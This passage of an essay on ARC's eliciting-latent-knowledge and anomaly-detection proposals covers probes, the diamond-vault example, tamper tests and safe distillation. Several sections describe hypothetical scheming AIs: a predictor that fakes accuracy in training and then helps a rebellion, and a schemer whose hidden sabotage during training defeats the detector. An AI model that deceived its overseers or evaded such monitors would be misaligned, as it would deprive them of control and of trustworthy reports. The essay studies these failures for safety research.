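A subtler test introduced Alice, a character who classifies texts correctly except when they are about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained with the 2022 method gave Alice's answer instead of the correct one. The probes had the same network, data and loss, and differed only in their random starting values, so this is probably the closest published experiment to a search that might return either Π₁ or Π₂. Such probes may not track a character's beliefs, however. In a related test, where the prompt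 stated Alice's opinion, a probe could have done just as well by checking whether two words matched.

Unlike a probe, an explanation of a network's loss must show how the weights produce good predictions. A record of which prompts end in "Banana" wouldn't do that, so the theorems don't apply directly to ARC's proposal. But Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people write. Such representations look a lot like knowledge, and they could well belong in an explanation of the loss.

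### What later work has found

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise the problem of the two reporters. In their example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers can't observe the sun, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable if it would choose the best available behaviour, as the training objective defines it, after any change to its environment. They prove that if a training strategy does not favour any robustly capable AI over another, it may produce one that simulates the evaluation instead of reporting its beliefs. This holds even if every evaluation during training was correct.

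The theorem rules out certainty only for strategies that depend on behaviour alone, and it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. A detector that examines the weights falls outside the theorem, which is an argument for ARC's approach. But a search that accepts any explanation with a low enough explained loss has a similar problem, because it could accept either Π₁ or Π₂. Looking inside the network helps only if the search has some criterion that favours one of them.

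*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the gap between weak and strong evaluators. It trains a language model under many levels of oversight, including the level in the input, and in deployment asks for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. If the feedback depends only on the model's answers, the theorem applies and success depends on how the model extrapolates.

Other work tests whether a model acts on the beliefs it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for both a probability and a decision in cases where the experimenter knows the truth. If a roughly rational agent acts on the probability it states, its decisions should add no information about the truth beyond that probability.

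Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of theft in each of 100 cases and calls the guards in 50 of them. Thefts occur in 45 of the cases where it calls the guards and in 25 of the others. The stated probability is accurate overall, since 70 thefts occur. But the model's decisions separate more likely thefts from less likely ones, so 70% can't be the belief behind them. The test can therefore show that a model doesn't act on the belief it reports. It can't certify a belief that passes, because it covers only one type of decision and only cases where the answer is available.

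### New events and familiar reasons

A detector that could tell the diamond from its image would still have to handle events that never occurred in training. In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano considers three reasons the diamond might appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. He says that detection "may work too well", because if the training data contains no attempted robberies, "nobody tries" explains all of it. That explanation fails when the AI defeats a robber, so the detector flags the clever defence as an anomaly, just as it would flag tampering.

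He gives some reasons to keep pursuing the approach. The owners could still use plans that no human understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. And if the aim is to catch a model that turns against its owners, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine.

A commenter replied that unusual reasons are the typical case. For example, a new cancer drug can't work for the normal reason if no earlier drug has worked. Christiano answered that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but needn't stay healthy for the normal reason. In the vault example, the explanation would then cover why a diamond that is there shows up on camera, but not why it is still there. This division is sensible, but the detector can apply it only if its explanation has separate parts for the diamond and for its image.

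The former ARC researcher describes a harder case, in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, so the diamond falls back into place. No nanobots appeared in training. The normal explanation still applies if it is "the AI stops anyone from removing the diamond", but not if it is "the door keeps robbers out". He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would separate tampering from this defence.

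He also expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar drill. Some of his colleagues at ARC thought it would take something more outlandish to trigger one. He isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

A scheming model may do harm for the same reason it behaved well in training. Christiano imagines a video predictor that wants as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately in training to survive, then gives false predictions in deployment to help a robot rebellion. As in Filan's objection to Xu, this may not count as a new mechanism, because the model is still doing whatever best serves its goal.

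When a commenter raised a similar case, Christiano replied that the detector could replace a decision with a constant. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth, and in training it always decides to. A sub-explanation that fixes the decision at truth-telling accounts for all the training behaviour but not for a deliberate lie, so the worst-case rule flags the lie even though the full explanation includes the scheming.

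This works for any decision that never varied in training, including harmless ones. If the AI also checks every input for fire but never found one in training, the rule can fix that answer at "no fire" and flag the AI the first time it saves the diamond from a real fire.

The detector can also fail if the scheming has already begun. The former researcher points out that a schemer might commit small, invisible acts of sabotage throughout training. Suppose it does so on 0.1% of inputs and the owners, unaware of this, set ε at 0.01%. An explanation that fixes the decision at "tell the truth" then covers only 99.9% of the training behaviour, less than the required 99.99%. Every acceptable sub-explanation must therefore include the choice to deceive, so the detector may not flag the later betrayal.

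### Two sensors with a common cause

Christiano's proposal for the clever defence uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, both the camera and the plate show what the owners expect. The proposal defines "the diamond is safe" as the earliest point at which the causal histories of the two readings meet. With only one sensor, the detector could not pick out a particular event in the chain that leads to the reading.

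The detector starts with sub-explanations that account for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the training cases where both readings look right. It keeps only those that also explain each reading separately on the new input, then looks for the one that explains the least about why the readings agree.

For a clever defence, such a sub-explanation must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because otherwise it couldn't explain either reading. It must also include the links from the diamond's safety to both sensors, because these explain why the readings agree in training. Together, these links explain why the readings agree now, so the input passes.

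The sub-explanation can include tampering's effects on the camera and on the plate but omit the correlation between them. Suppose the network predicts that the tampering has a 50% chance of success, and that both sensors will look right if it succeeds and neither will if it fails. Each sensor then has a 0.5 probability of looking right, and the probability that both do is also 0.5. An estimate that treats the effects as independent gives only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap shows that something outside the normal explanation links the readings, so the detector flags the input.

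The proposal still depends on how the explanation describes the common cause. Suppose a thief leaves a replica with the right appearance and weight. The replica passes if the common cause is "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the plate", but should be flagged if it is "the original diamond is on the plate". Both descriptions fit the training data. More sensors would rule out more replicas, but it would still be unclear what each new sensor's reading has in common with the others. Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

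### The fragility of tampering

A related proposal relies on tampering being hard to do only partially. The intuition goes back to ARC's 2021 report, where Christiano and colleagues observe that a faked scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. A screen in front of a camera could show anything, so it shows an ordinary vault only if someone chose the right pictures.

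According to the former researcher, ARC later hoped to turn this into a test that would delete some actions from the AI's plan and use the predictor to determine what the cameras would show. If an honest plan loses the step that locks the door, a robber may take the diamond, which is a bad outcome but a consistent one, because every camera shows an empty plate. If a dishonest plan feeds false pictures to two cameras and loses one of those steps, one camera shows a diamond and the other doesn't, and that inconsistency is evidence of tampering.

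In this form, the test has an advantage over detectors based on the training loss, because it doesn't require a choice between Π₁ and Π₂. The former researcher likes the idea but lists several problems:

- ARC had no method for deleting parts of a plan written in a form that humans can't read. If the plan were in English, anyone could simply delete sentences. He thinks experiments that disturb a model's activations to expose deception are promising, but doesn't see why they need ARC's explanations.
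- A plan with 50 actions has about a quadrillion subsets. He expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Deleting that one action removes all the tampering at once, and the scene stays coherent.
- The robber might tamper too. If an honest AI protects every camera and the test deletes half of its actions, the robber gets to half of the cameras. The scene becomes incoherent, and the test accuses the honest AI. According to the former researcher, ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution.

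One answer to the problem of hired helpers is to delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works. The explanation would include "the helpers will tamper with the first camera" and "the helpers will tamper with the second camera", and deleting either would make the predicted scene incoherent. But the explanation of an honest plan also relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and the former researcher has no idea what the predicted scene would look like without that fact. Deleting parts of explanations instead of actions also brings back the original problem, because two explanations of the same success may have different parts to delete.

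### A slow model that defines the right answer

Safe distillation removes the uncertainty about what counts as an anomaly. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues consider a slow network s that the owners trust and a fast network f that they don't. Both learned the same task and give similar outputs on D. The owners look for a set of arguments Π that explains this similarity, so that the following estimate is low:

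G(average over D of ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² | Π)

The expression ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² measures how far apart the two outputs are. For a new input x\*, G then estimates what the slow network would say, using Π and a record of the fast network's computation:

G(s(x\*) | Π, record of f on x\*)

If the estimate differs from f(x\*), the reason for the two networks' agreement may no longer hold, and the owners have grounds not to rely on f.

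Explanations can tie here too. Suppose f has two internal signals, and both equal the answer s gives, either 0 or 1, on every training input. Π₁ connects the answer to signal 1, and Π₂ connects it to signal 2. On x\*, signal 1 is 0 and signal 2 is 1, so G estimates s(x\*) as 0 from Π₁ and as 1 from Π₂. But s(x\*) has a definite value, and the owners can run s on x\* to find out which estimate is wrong.

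This makes disagreement between detectors useful. Suppose detectors based on Π₁ and Π₂ disagree about 2% of a million inputs, and s takes 100 times as much compute to run as f. Running s on those 20,000 inputs takes as much compute as 2 million runs of f, while running it on every input would take as much as 100 million. Running s would also resolve every false alarm, so the owners could use many tied explanations and run s on any input that at least one of them flagged.

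Random checks can also put an upper bound on how often a detector is wrong. If the owners run s on 3,000 random inputs from deployment and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate on such inputs is below 0.1%. But that doesn't protect them from a model that acts against them on one input in a million, since the sample would include such an input only about 0.3% of the time. Agreement between the detectors doesn't protect them either, because all the explanations may be wrong in the same way.

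The former researcher doubts that the trusted model would help much in finding Π. Suppose the trusted model s is the minimax algorithm, which plays chess by working through every possible continuation, and f is a strong neural network that usually chooses the same moves. He can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in an exhaustive search. He has the same doubt about a slow trusted model that reasons at length or looks things up on the internet, because an explanation of why f agrees with it would have to include facts about what it finds there. Safe distillation defines a correct answer for the detector but doesn't make that answer easy to estimate.

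No slow model computes whether something happened for "the usual reason". One detector can pass the nanobot defence and another flag it without any difference over where the diamond is or what the network computed, because they classify reasons differently. Further computation can't show that either classification is mistaken. The owners could decide that nanobots count as normal, but that would be a choice about what they want from the detector.

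Even then, the limit of 2δ/t on how often two detectors disagree about training inputs holds, given its assumptions about G, because it concerns only whether they agree. If ε is large enough and the good mechanisms can be separated from the bad, the worst-case rule also flags any input whose success depends entirely on bad mechanisms, however anyone classifies the nanobots. But the false alarm rate has no definite value until someone decides which new reasons are acceptable.

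The theft in the vault has features of both situations. Whether the diamond is gone is a matter of fact, as s(x\*) is, but the owners have no trusted model that can compute it. They can check by opening the vault, but only after carrying out the plan the detector was meant to evaluate.
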